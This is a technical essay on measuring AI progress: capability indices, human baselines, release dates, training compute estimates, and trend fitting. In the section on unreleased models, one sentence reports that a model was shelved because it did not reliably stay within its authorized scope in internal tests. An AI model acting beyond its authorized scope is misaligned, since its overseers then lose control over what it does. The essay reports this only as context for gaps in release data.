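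Small errors in capability also become large errors in time. If a model's ECI is 5 points too high, the converted horizon is about twice as long as it should be. The problem gets worse when the trend is extended beyond the data. Ho and colleagues extend theirs to October 2028 and convert the result to a horizon of 17 weeks. Their formula gives 17 weeks for a capability of about 4.5 if a week counts as 168 hours. The same horizon would be 71 working weeks of 40 hours, the more natural unit for human labor.

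### Placing people on the scale

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* gives the scale a different outside reference. The lab collected human scores from the literature, sorted them into groups, and fitted each group as if it were another model. These are the main groups and the scores behind them:

| Group | Capability | Scores |
|---|---|---|
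| Average humans | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH Level 5 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 69.7% and 81.2%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performers | 4.53 | MATH Level 5 90%, GeoBench 90% |

On this version of the scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro is level with the domain experts and GPT-5 is at 2.81. The lab changed both the benchmarks and the anchor, so its values don't match those in the 2025 paper. It says it removed TriviaQA, but it lists a TriviaQA score for average humans. The lab estimates that the leading models passed average humans in December 2022, skilled generalists in February 2024 and domain experts in May 2025. It extends the trend to predict that they will reach the top performers around October 2027.

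The human values rest on very little data. Only the skilled generalists have the four scores that Ho and colleagues required of a model, and their MATH score comes from a single computer science student. The 79.6% on PRBench Finance measures how often human experts agreed with each other, not how well they would do on the tasks.

The top performers' value is the least reliable. It is based on two scores, one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the other from a top player on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from pictures. GeoBench is one of the benchmarks that the single scale predicts badly. The lab's interval for the 2027 date, May 2027 to March 2028, leaves out the uncertainty in the top performers' value. The date is too weakly supported to use for planning.

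With every benchmark included, average humans scored above both skilled generalists and domain experts. Researchers had mostly given the common-sense tests to ordinary volunteers and the hard science tests to specialists. The program therefore rated the volunteers highly for doing well on tests where AI models did poorly, with almost no data on how the volunteers would do at graduate-level science. The lab got a sensible order of human groups only after removing eight benchmarks, including ARC-AGI, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, most of which are easy for people but have been hard for AI models.

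The lab then filled in some of the missing scores by assuming that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average humans had scored above 90%. This moved most of the expert groups back above the average humans, whose value was still implausibly high. Missing data therefore explains part of the problem. The rest may be more fundamental, because a single scale cannot represent differences in what people and AI models find difficult.

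Even a well-measured human value would describe only performance on benchmarks. The lab warns that a model that scores at the level of domain experts can't necessarily replace them, because their work involves ambiguity, judgement and long projects. The human studies also differed in their conditions, including time limits, pay and access to tools.

### How much one number leaves out

Among AI models alone, a single number works better. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The long time span inflates these correlations too.

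Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for what remains after removing general ability. It applied principal component analysis, the method Ruan and colleagues had used, to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variation. All its weights were positive and fairly similar, so a model with a high value on it tends to do well across the benchmarks.

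The second component had positive weights on tests of computer use and office work, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and negative weights on some vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This component was barely larger than those in random data of the same shape, so the statistical evidence for it is modest.

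The first component's share is much smaller than the nearly 80% that Ruan and colleagues found. Epoch AI's narrower selection of models probably accounts for some of the difference, because general ability explains less of the variation in scores when models are closer in ability. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using those of the most similar models, which could make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

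Other data show the same pattern. Ho and colleagues found that their scale underpredicted Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified and overpredicted Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On GeoBench, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Among the nine entries with an ECI of around 140, the four Claude entries average about 60% on the mock AIME, while the other five average 73%. So a company choosing a model for mathematics would lose useful information by looking only at the overall index.

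The analysis doesn't explain why one component is so large. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies many tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one.

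The difference matters when someone uses ECI to predict performance on unfamiliar work. In the deep world, a model with a higher ECI should do better at that work, but in the contingent world it should do so only if its developers have trained for something similar. Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. An uncontaminated test of an unusual skill would be better evidence, but outsiders don't know what companies have trained on, so they can't easily tell which skills are unusual for a model.

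Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics alongside the general one. GPT-6 Astra scores 164 in software engineering and 170 in mathematics, but this doesn't show that it is better at mathematics than at programming, because each index has its own unit. If both use the usual two anchors, 20 points on either index is the improvement in that subject from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. If mathematics improved more over that period, a point in mathematics represents a larger gain. The indices are still good for comparing models within a subject.

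### Four abilities in place of one

The Policy Lab's researchers built a version with four abilities in 2026. Its equation is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = g_b + (1-g_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\Big)$$

Here θ is model *m*'s level in ability *k*, *a* is how much benchmark *b* depends on that ability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *g* is the score from guessing. The formula adds the abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A version that required every ability at once did not converge.

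The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks most closely tied to each:

- fluid intelligence, from abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI;
- scientific knowledge and reasoning, from tests such as GPQA and FrontierMath;
- agentic capabilities, from long practical tasks such as SWE-Bench Pro;
- "legacy QA", from older question-answering tests.

A single number could not show that the leading models scored above every human group in scientific knowledge but below most groups in fluid intelligence.

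There is far too little data to fit the model reliably. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the program at first produced different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore assumed that higher human groups must be at least as good as lower ones at everything, and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the one before. With these assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four abilities, but four runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently from the other six, mainly on the agentic axis. The best models had probably passed average humans in fluid intelligence in those six runs, but not in the other four.

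The assumption about families also makes the model less reliable as a historical record. The expected improvement grows with the time between releases, so where scores are scarce, part of the upward trend comes from the assumption rather than from the scores. This problem is worst for legacy QA, because nobody had run its most characteristic tests on the newest models. Ho and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving dates out of their fit.

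The four-ability model predicted scores left out of the fit far better than a one-ability version did. But that comparison included the human groups and the tests that people find easy, which are the data that a single scale handles worst, so it doesn't establish that AI models by themselves need four numbers. For a multi-year series of AI models, one overall index with a few subject indices beside it seems the better choice until the table of scores is much more complete.

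### When the mix of tests changes

An overall index can start rising faster even if no skill is improving faster. Suppose mathematics improves by 20 points a year and everything else by 10, both at a constant rate. If mathematics accounts for 20% of the index, the index rises by 12 points a year. If its share grows to 60%, the index rises by 16 points a year, which is a third faster.

The mix of skills that the scale measures can change even if nobody deliberately changes the benchmarks' weights. A benchmark has little influence on a model's value when the model scores near 0% or 100%, so different benchmarks determine the value at different levels of ability. If the easy tests are mostly about common sense and the hard ones mostly about mathematics, the scale measures mainly common sense in early models and mathematics in recent ones. Some critics think this shift contributed to the apparent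 acceleration of 2024, when reasoning models and many new reasoning tests arrived at about the same time. The bias can also make progress look slower, if newer tests concentrate on skills that improve slowly.

An analyst can test whether a changing mix of subjects caused a bend in the overall index by fitting each subject separately. If none of the subject indices bends at the same date, the changing mix is the likely cause. A bend in every subject makes real acceleration more plausible, but the mix can also change within a subject. Mathematics tests, for instance, have moved from school word problems to research-level questions, which may draw on different skills.

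## Adding release dates and training compute

Ho and colleagues estimated model capability without using release dates or training compute, so an analyst has to add both afterwards. A wrong date moves a model's point sideways on a chart of capability against release date, but doesn't change its capability value. A wrong compute figure does the same on a chart of capability against compute.

### Choosing a date

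A model can be dated to when training ends, when the developer announces it, when some users get access, or when everyone does. The developer may later release an updated version under the same name. Epoch AI's *Records*, which documents its database of AI models, lists one date field for a model's "publication, announcement, or release date". Epoch AI enters the 15th if only the month is known and July 1 if only the year is known.

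At 14 ECI points a year, a two-month error in a release date equals about 2.3 points. A date based on the year alone could be six months off, or 7 points.

These three models show how far apart the dates can be:

| Model | Announcement | Wider access | Date in Epoch AI's September 2026 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | July 2023 (all developers) | March 14, 2023 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023) | November 6, 2023 | same day (preview for all paying developers) | January 25, 2024 |
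| Grok 3 | February 18, 2025 | April 2025 (API) | April 9, 2025 |

Epoch AI's table probably has the wrong date for GPT-4 Turbo. Crouse reported in *OpenAI DevDay* (2023) that OpenAI announced the model on November 6. OpenAI opened a preview to all paying developers that day and promised a stable version in the coming weeks. The table's date is 80 days later and matches its date for GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jan 2024), so Epoch AI may have entered the date of a later update.

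Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is harder to date. TechSpot covered the launch livestream and included an xAI post dated February 18. ETCentric's *xAI Launches Grok 3 as Standalone and for X Premium+ Subs* (2025) reported that only paying subscribers had access at first. Developers could use the model through an API from April, according to AIN's *Elon Musk's xAI makes its flagship Grok 3 model available via API* (2025). Microsoft added it to its cloud service on May 19, according to the company's *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025).

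The April date is defensible because outside evaluators usually test models through an API. The API version may also have differed from the one that subscribers used in February. AIN noted that the API version could process less text at once than xAI had previously stated.

### When a date changes the trend

Most date errors have little effect on a trend fitted to record-setting models. For example, GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023) has an ECI of 126.0, just below GPT-4's 126.2, so it never set a record and its date doesn't affect the trend.

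GPT-4's release date matters much more. Epoch AI fits a separate line to the record-setting models that came before reasoning models or didn't use their methods. The line runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and rises by about 6.4 points a year. Dating GPT-4 to mid-July 2023 instead of March 14 is also defensible, because OpenAI had opened it to all developers by then. With the other nine dates unchanged, the slope becomes 7.9 points a year, which makes progress look almost a quarter faster. The effect is large because GPT-4 is the first point on the line and nearly a year earlier than the second.

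Grok 3's date also affects the line by determining whether the model is grouped with reasoning models. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 27, 2025) as a reasoning model, and counts earlier models as non-reasoning unless they are on a short list of exceptions. With its April date, Grok 3 falls in the reasoning group and sets no record there. With its February date and no exception, it would fall in the non-reasoning group, where its 139.1 would be the highest value. GPT-4.5, at 137.6, would then no longer set a record, and the slope would rise from 6.4 to 6.7.

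Errors also occur when different versions of a model share a name. Anthropic released one Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and another in October, with ECI values of 130.0 and 134.3. Anyone who paired the October score with the June date would place 4.3 points of progress four months too early. A later version can also score lower than an earlier one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has values of 144.6 for the March 2025 version, 143.0 for the May version and 145.8 for the June version.

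For a record of what the public could use, the best release date is probably the first day outside users could access the exact version that evaluators tested. Someone studying the economic effects of AI might prefer the date of general access. Applying the same rule to every model matters more than which rule is used. If every date is two months late, the slope of the trend line stays the same, but a few inconsistent dates near either end can change it noticeably.

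### Models that a release-date series omits

A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. A series based on public releases therefore lags behind what the leading companies have.

Restricted models may be missing from a record. Epoch AI's September 2026 table has no row for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but METR had added an early version to its time-horizon chart in May, so the two series have different sets of leading models for the same months. Other models get no public release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

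A constant delay between training and release doesn't affect the slope of the capability trend, but a growing delay makes development look slower than it is. Suppose companies released models two months after finishing them in 2023 and six months after finishing them in 2026. A 2023 model and a 2026 model released 36 months apart would have been finished 32 months apart, so the trend by release date would understate the speed of development by 11%.

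Changes in release policy can also look like changes in the pace of research. If several companies hold back their best models, the record flattens, then jumps when they release them. An analyst should check what the companies announced at the time before concluding that research slowed down or sped up.

The end of training would be a better date for studying development, but companies seldom publish it. A practical compromise is to list unreleased models with whatever dates and scores exist but leave them out of the main trend. Their scores often come only from the developer, which makes them less reliable than scores for models that anyone can test.

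### Counting the operations

Training compute is harder to establish than a date, because outsiders usually have to calculate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two standard methods. The first counts the operations that the training run requires:

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token. If the developer trains on the same text more than once, its tokens are counted again on every pass.

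Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case because Meta disclosed so much about it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This equals the figure Meta gives, but it is a slight simplification. NVIDIA, which makes the chips Meta used, puts the work for one training sequence at 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, the full run comes to about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 9% more than Meta's figure. The simple formula ignores attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to each other, and this probably explains the difference.

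The formula needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses about 22 billion for each token. Entering the larger number would overstate its training compute almost elevenfold.

### Working from the hardware

The second method starts from the chips:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization}$$

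Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs.

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model, all on NVIDIA's H100 chips. That is the equivalent of 16,384 chips running for 78 days. The H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used, and Meta reports a utilization of 41% for the main configuration with 16,384 chips. In seconds, the calculation is

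$$(1.11 \times 10^{11}) \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.41 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This estimate is 18% above Meta's figure. Time lost to breakdowns may explain some of the gap. During one 54-day period, Meta's engineers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, mostly from hardware problems, though the chips spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. If a tenth of the listed chip-hours went to interruptions, the estimate falls to about 4.1 × 10²⁵, the same as the fuller count based on NVIDIA's figure.

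If Meta had not published its utilization, the typical range would have given a training compute estimate of 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A wrong guess about the number format would cause a larger error, because the H100's peak speed doubles in an 8-bit format. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, since the hardware method usually depends on an assumed utilization.

The two methods agree less well for Meta's two smaller models. The table uses 15 trillion tokens for those models and a utilization of 41% throughout.

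| Model | Counting operations | Chip-hours | From the hardware | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.46 million | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 million | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.84 million | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

The small models may have run at lower utilization, or their chip-hours may include work besides the main training run. Either way, estimates for a well-documented model can differ by a factor of three depending on the method. A series that switches between methods could show a trend in compute that is partly due to the change in method.

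### Estimates for undisclosed models

When a developer publishes neither set of inputs, Epoch AI may estimate compute from benchmark scores. Using models with known compute, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the scores of the model in question. It checks the estimates by leaving out some of the scores, and combines the estimates with whatever is known about the developer's hardware. For leading models of 2024, it fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family, because older models needed more compute to reach the same scores.

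These estimates are reasonable guesses about the size of a training run, but they can't be used to study how capability depends on compute, because Epoch AI assumed that relationship to produce them. If a developer used a better method to match a model trained with four times as much compute, the curve would assign the new model roughly the larger amount, and the data would not show the improvement. Epoch AI therefore advises analysts to exclude such estimates when comparing benchmark scores with compute, and they can easily do so using the database's field for estimation method.

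Epoch AI also grades its confidence in each record, and each grade corresponds to a 90% interval. The last column compares the possible error with the growth of the largest training runs, which Epoch AI estimates to be fivefold per year.

| Grade | True value probably within | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 | 8 months |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | 17 months |
| Speculative | a factor of 31 | 26 months |

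These factors apply in both directions, so the top of a Speculative interval is almost a thousand times the bottom. GPT-4's estimate is Speculative because Epoch AI had to infer the model's training time and hardware from secondhand reports. An estimate that needs only an assumption about utilization still counts as Confident. MedBERT, a medical language model, has the middle grade because its developers reported that one chip ran for a week but did not report the number format, which could change the result by a factor of four.

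The grade describes whichever is least certain of compute, parameters and the amount of training data. This is usually compute, but not always, so a low grade doesn't necessarily mean the compute figure is poor. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the grades have referred to 90% intervals only since June 2024, which matters to anyone using an older copy of the database.

### What the compute figure leaves out

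Even an exact figure for the final training run omits some of the computation behind a model's performance. For recent models, the largest omission is probably reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Developers do this during post-training, after pre-training the model on the main body of text.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so ignoring post-training changed estimates of the total by only about 1%. Around September 2024, the methods behind reasoning models made it worthwhile to use far more compute for post-training. Epoch AI cites one estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and an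 estimate based on parameters and training text would then miss half of the total. Epoch AI expected growth this fast to end within little more than a year.

GPT-5 scores 12 ECI points higher than GPT-4.5, which was released a little over five months earlier, even though Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT generation was about 100 times as large as the last, and continuing that pattern would have required around 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training could match the results of spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the old kind. The dollar amounts and the tenfold saving are approximate, and the saving varies by benchmark.

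The record should therefore list post-training compute separately, but Epoch AI's documentation is inconsistent about where fine-tuning is counted. One page defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning, while another puts fine-tuning in its own column. A March 2026 copy of the database on DataHub lists another field for post-training compute. Anyone comparing models should check which stages of training each total includes.

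When a model is trained on another model's output, its compute total also depends on whether the other model's training is counted. A developer can use a large model to write training examples for a smaller one, or train the smaller one to imitate it, which researchers call distillation. Meta used the 405B model to improve its smaller Llama models during post-training. Counting operations gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for the 8B model, but including all the compute used to train the 405B model would raise that more than fiftyfold.

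Neither number is clearly right. The smaller one leaves out the compute used to train the large model, and the larger one counts the same training run for every model that benefits from it. Epoch AI raises the question of how to count this compute but doesn't settle it. It does include an existing model's training compute when a developer builds directly on that model, so two ways of using a larger model can lead to very different totals. Meta also allows others to use Llama 3.1's output for synthetic data and distillation, so the larger model's compute may come from a different company.

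Training compute figures also leave out failed runs and experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports, based on media accounts, that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers. If experiments are counted, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Experiments usually inform several models, so dividing the compute they use among those models would be largely arbitrary.

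Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses while answering. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 varied widely when only its thinking budget changed. On a chart of capability against training compute, such differences would look like effects of training.

All of these omissions have probably grown since 2024. If so, recorded compute understates the true total more for recent models than for older ones, and gains that came from uncounted compute can be wrongly credited to better methods.

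### Compute is best known for models that don't set records

Epoch AI's database has a date for nearly all of its 3,731 models, but a training compute figure for only 1,429 (38%) and reported utilization for only 63. Because the database goes back to 1950, the 38% is a poor estimate of the share of recent commercial models that have a compute figure.

Training compute is hardest to establish for the leading models. All 23 record-setting models on Epoch AI's two trend lines are closed models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Llama 3.1 405B, which is unusually well documented, came close to setting a record. Its ECI of 129.0 is one point below that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released a month earlier. Epoch AI's September 2026 table gives a capability value for each of the closed models of 2026 but has no column for compute. Unless their developers disclose the inputs,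 compute estimates for these models have to rely on partial hardware reports, leaks or benchmark scores, and would usually be Speculative under Epoch AI's grading.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, and the developer often states the number of training tokens. Analysts can estimate training compute from these two numbers, so those who need both capability and compute will end up with mostly open models in the later years, which biases the combined series.

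A series that switches from leading closed models to open ones falls behind the frontier. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, about five points below Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. If a series followed the leading closed models in 2024 and open models five points behind them in 2026, it would show a two-year gain of 23 points instead of 28.

Open models may also look more efficient than they are. Some were trained on the output of larger models whose training compute isn't included in their totals, and developers may tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. But companies with closed models may have better, unpublished training methods. If so, a sample of open models understates what the best developers can do with a given amount of compute. It is unclear which effect is larger, and adding more open models to the sample would not answer that.

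Choosing the models with the most compute wouldn't solve the problem either, because they aren't always the most capable. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that most of the best-performing models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs had grown much faster. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform the best models from competing companies. The capability and compute in each row therefore have to belong to the same model, since pairing a year's best capability with its largest training run can combine figures from two different models.

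### What to record for each model

A single date and a single compute figure are enough for a chart, but not for checking or correcting it later. For each model, a useful record includes:

- the exact version that evaluators tested, and its own release date;
- the dates of the announcement, the first outside access and general access, with a note of who had access at each stage;
- the end of training and the start of internal use, if the developer has disclosed them;
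- whether each date is exact to the day, the month or only the year;
- whether the model is public, restricted, internal or shelved;
- total parameters, parameters used per token, training tokens and the number of passes over the data;
- the type and number of chips, chip-hours, number format and utilization, with a mark on every assumed value;
- the result of each estimation method, its interval, and a clear flag on any estimate based on benchmark scores;
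- separate figures for pre-training and post-training, with "unknown" instead of zero where the developer has published nothing;
- any model it was built on, distilled from or trained on the output of, with that model's compute in a separate field.

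## Measuring the speed of progress and detecting a change in it

To measure the speed of progress, analysts usually fit a straight line through the record-setting models by least squares and read off its slope.

Ho and colleagues' main estimate is that capability rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the estimate to 0.42 (0.37 to 0.46). The two intervals barely overlap because neither includes uncertainty about when the record should begin. Over three years, the faster rate takes the best models to about 4.5 units and the slower one to about 3.8, a difference equal to two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

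We can also use the rate of progress to convert gaps in capability into time. The ten best models in the paper were within about 0.2 units of each other. At 0.55 units a year, that is a little over four months of progress, so the companies that built them were probably only months apart.

### Why record-setters tend to look too good

Every capability value contains some error, and a model is more likely to set a record if its error happens to be positive. Suppose five models are equally capable and their values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 ECI points. The highest of the five values will be about 2.3 points too high on average. The excess grows with the number of models:

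| Equally capable models | Average excess of the highest value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |

At 14 points a year, an excess of 2.3 points is two months of progress.

A constant excess raises the whole line without changing its slope. If the number of close competitors grew from two to ten over three years, the excess would grow by 2 points, adding about 0.7 points a year to the slope. But the errors have probably shrunk, since GPT-4's 90% interval is 9.3 points wide and GPT-5.5 Pro's is 5.9. Smaller errors reduce the excess, so the net effect on the long-run slope is probably small. The effect on a single record can still be large compared with a few months of progress.

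The top of Epoch AI's September 2026 table shows how little can decide what counts as a record:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 | no |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 | no |

Opus 5 would also be a record-setter if the value for Fable 5 were one point lower and the value for GPT-5.5 Pro were slightly lower. When a model is overrated, later models have to beat its inflated value to set a record.

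Repeating the fit on resampled scores does not remove this bias, because each refit again favors models whose errors are positive. A better check is to choose models by a rule that ignores their scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this by repeating its analysis on the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its broad conclusions stayed the same.

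A trend line through only the record-setting models also leaves out the time between records. From June 9 until GPT-6 Astra's release on September 3, 2026, the highest value in the series stayed at 162.5, while the trend line rose from 162.0 to 165.3. If the gaps between records became longer, the best available model would spend more time below the line, but this would affect the line only after the next record.

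Finally, a series of record highs always rises, even when the underlying values fluctuate at random. A straight line that closely fits record highs is therefore weaker evidence of steady progress than one that fits ordinary data equally well.

### Three estimates of the 2024 speed-up

If progress sped up at some point, one straight line through the whole period describes neither part well. Three analyses of largely the same models found a faster rate after 2024, though they drew the lines differently:

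| Analysis | Slower rate | Faster rate | How the lines divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, data to November 2025 | 0.352 units a year (about 8 points) | 0.689 units a year (about 16 points) | at one date, April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | at one date, April 8, 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | non-reasoning and reasoning models |

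Ho and colleagues used a program to find the date of the break. The slope after the break was 1.95 times the slope before it, just below the factor of two they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration. When they included data from before 2023, the factor was about 1.7 and the break came in mid-2024.

Epoch AI's analysis of data to December 2025 covered 149 models, 17 of them record-setters. The researchers fitted a line with one break, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break and keeping the one with the smallest squared error. This broken line did better than a single straight line on both AIC and BIC, two measures of fit that penalize extra parameters. When they resampled the record-setters 2,000 times, it did better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. This is fairly good evidence against one constant rate, but the size and date of the change are uncertain.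 The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break. The researchers did not compare the broken line with a smooth exponential curve, so their result doesn't establish that the change was sudden.

In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted one line to 10 record-setting non-reasoning models and another to 13 reasoning models, without requiring the lines to meet. On September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line was at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

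The gap probably explains some of the disagreement between the analyses. In Epoch AI's earlier analysis, the two segments had to join, so the line could not jump in September 2024. It could only approximate a jump by starting to rise earlier and more steeply, which would put the break several months before the first reasoning models and make the later slope higher than 14.

### The slower rate depends on where the record starts

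The first model in a table automatically sets a record, however weak it is. This strongly affects the estimated rate before the break, because few record-setters come from that period. In Epoch AI's analysis of data to December 2025, six of the 17 record-setters came before April 8, 2024, and four of those six date from December 2021 to March 2022. Epoch AI advises caution with values from before 2023.

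Refitting the same published values with different starting points, and keeping the break at April 8, 2024, gives these slopes:

| First record-setter | Before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 (as published) | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | 10.6 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.7 | 16.2 |

LLaMA-65B has a value of 109 in this edition, well below the 118.6 of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, so it counts as a record only if the table starts in 2023. Including it makes early progress look fast, because GPT-4 followed less than three weeks later with a value 17 points higher. Starting at GPT-4 makes it look very slow, because no model was far ahead of GPT-4 for more than a year. Epoch AI started its September 2026 line at GPT-4 because it judged this to be the first genuinely leading model in the standard data.

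The later rate stays between 15.5 and 16.2 points a year, so it is much better established than the claim that progress was previously half as fast. That claim needs a defensible starting point and several good measurements from the early years, and the series has few such measurements.

The starting point also affects how much of the speed-up to attribute to reasoning models. Within Epoch AI's non-reasoning group, the record rose only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then 10 points in the less than 11 months to GPT-4.5. The group's average of 6 points a year therefore combines a very slow year with a fast one. Some of the faster progress came before OpenAI released any reasoning model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already 2.4 points above GPT-4 Turbo in June 2024.

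One possible explanation is that GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it came out, so other models spent a year catching up. Another is that GPT-4's estimated value is too high. If its true value is at the bottom of its 90% interval, 120.8, the gain over those 13 months was 6.8 points, and progress was much less uneven. Either way, reasoning models probably do not account for the whole change in slope.

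### Testing eight curves on four measures

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared more kinds of curve and tested them by how well they predicted later results. It used four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a value for GPT-3.5;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- a mathematics index, fitted to results on individual questions from several tests;
- an index fitted to results on individual tasks in WeirdML V2.

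The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the curves' formulas, *t* is the time since the first observation, and the other letters are constants that the program estimates.

| Curve | Form | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a+bt$ | a constant rate |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | a possible jump and a new rate with reasoning models |
| Optional break | one line, or two that meet | at most one change of rate |
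| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | a slowly rising rate |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | a rate that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$ | a rising rate, with *p* above 1 |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | a rate that grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | growth without limit as *t* approaches *t*₀ |

The second measure is the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means the time horizon is growing exponentially, and an exponential curve means it is growing faster than exponentially.

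To test a curve, the researchers fitted it to the early part of a series and measured its error over the next six months. They then added one more observation, refitted the curve and repeated the test, continuing to the end of the data. They judged the curve with the lowest average error to be the best at forecasting. This is a harder test than fitting the whole series at once, because a flexible curve can follow past values closely and still predict badly. The researchers also dropped observations to see whether a different curve came out best, and treated any that sometimes did as roughly equal to the original best curve.

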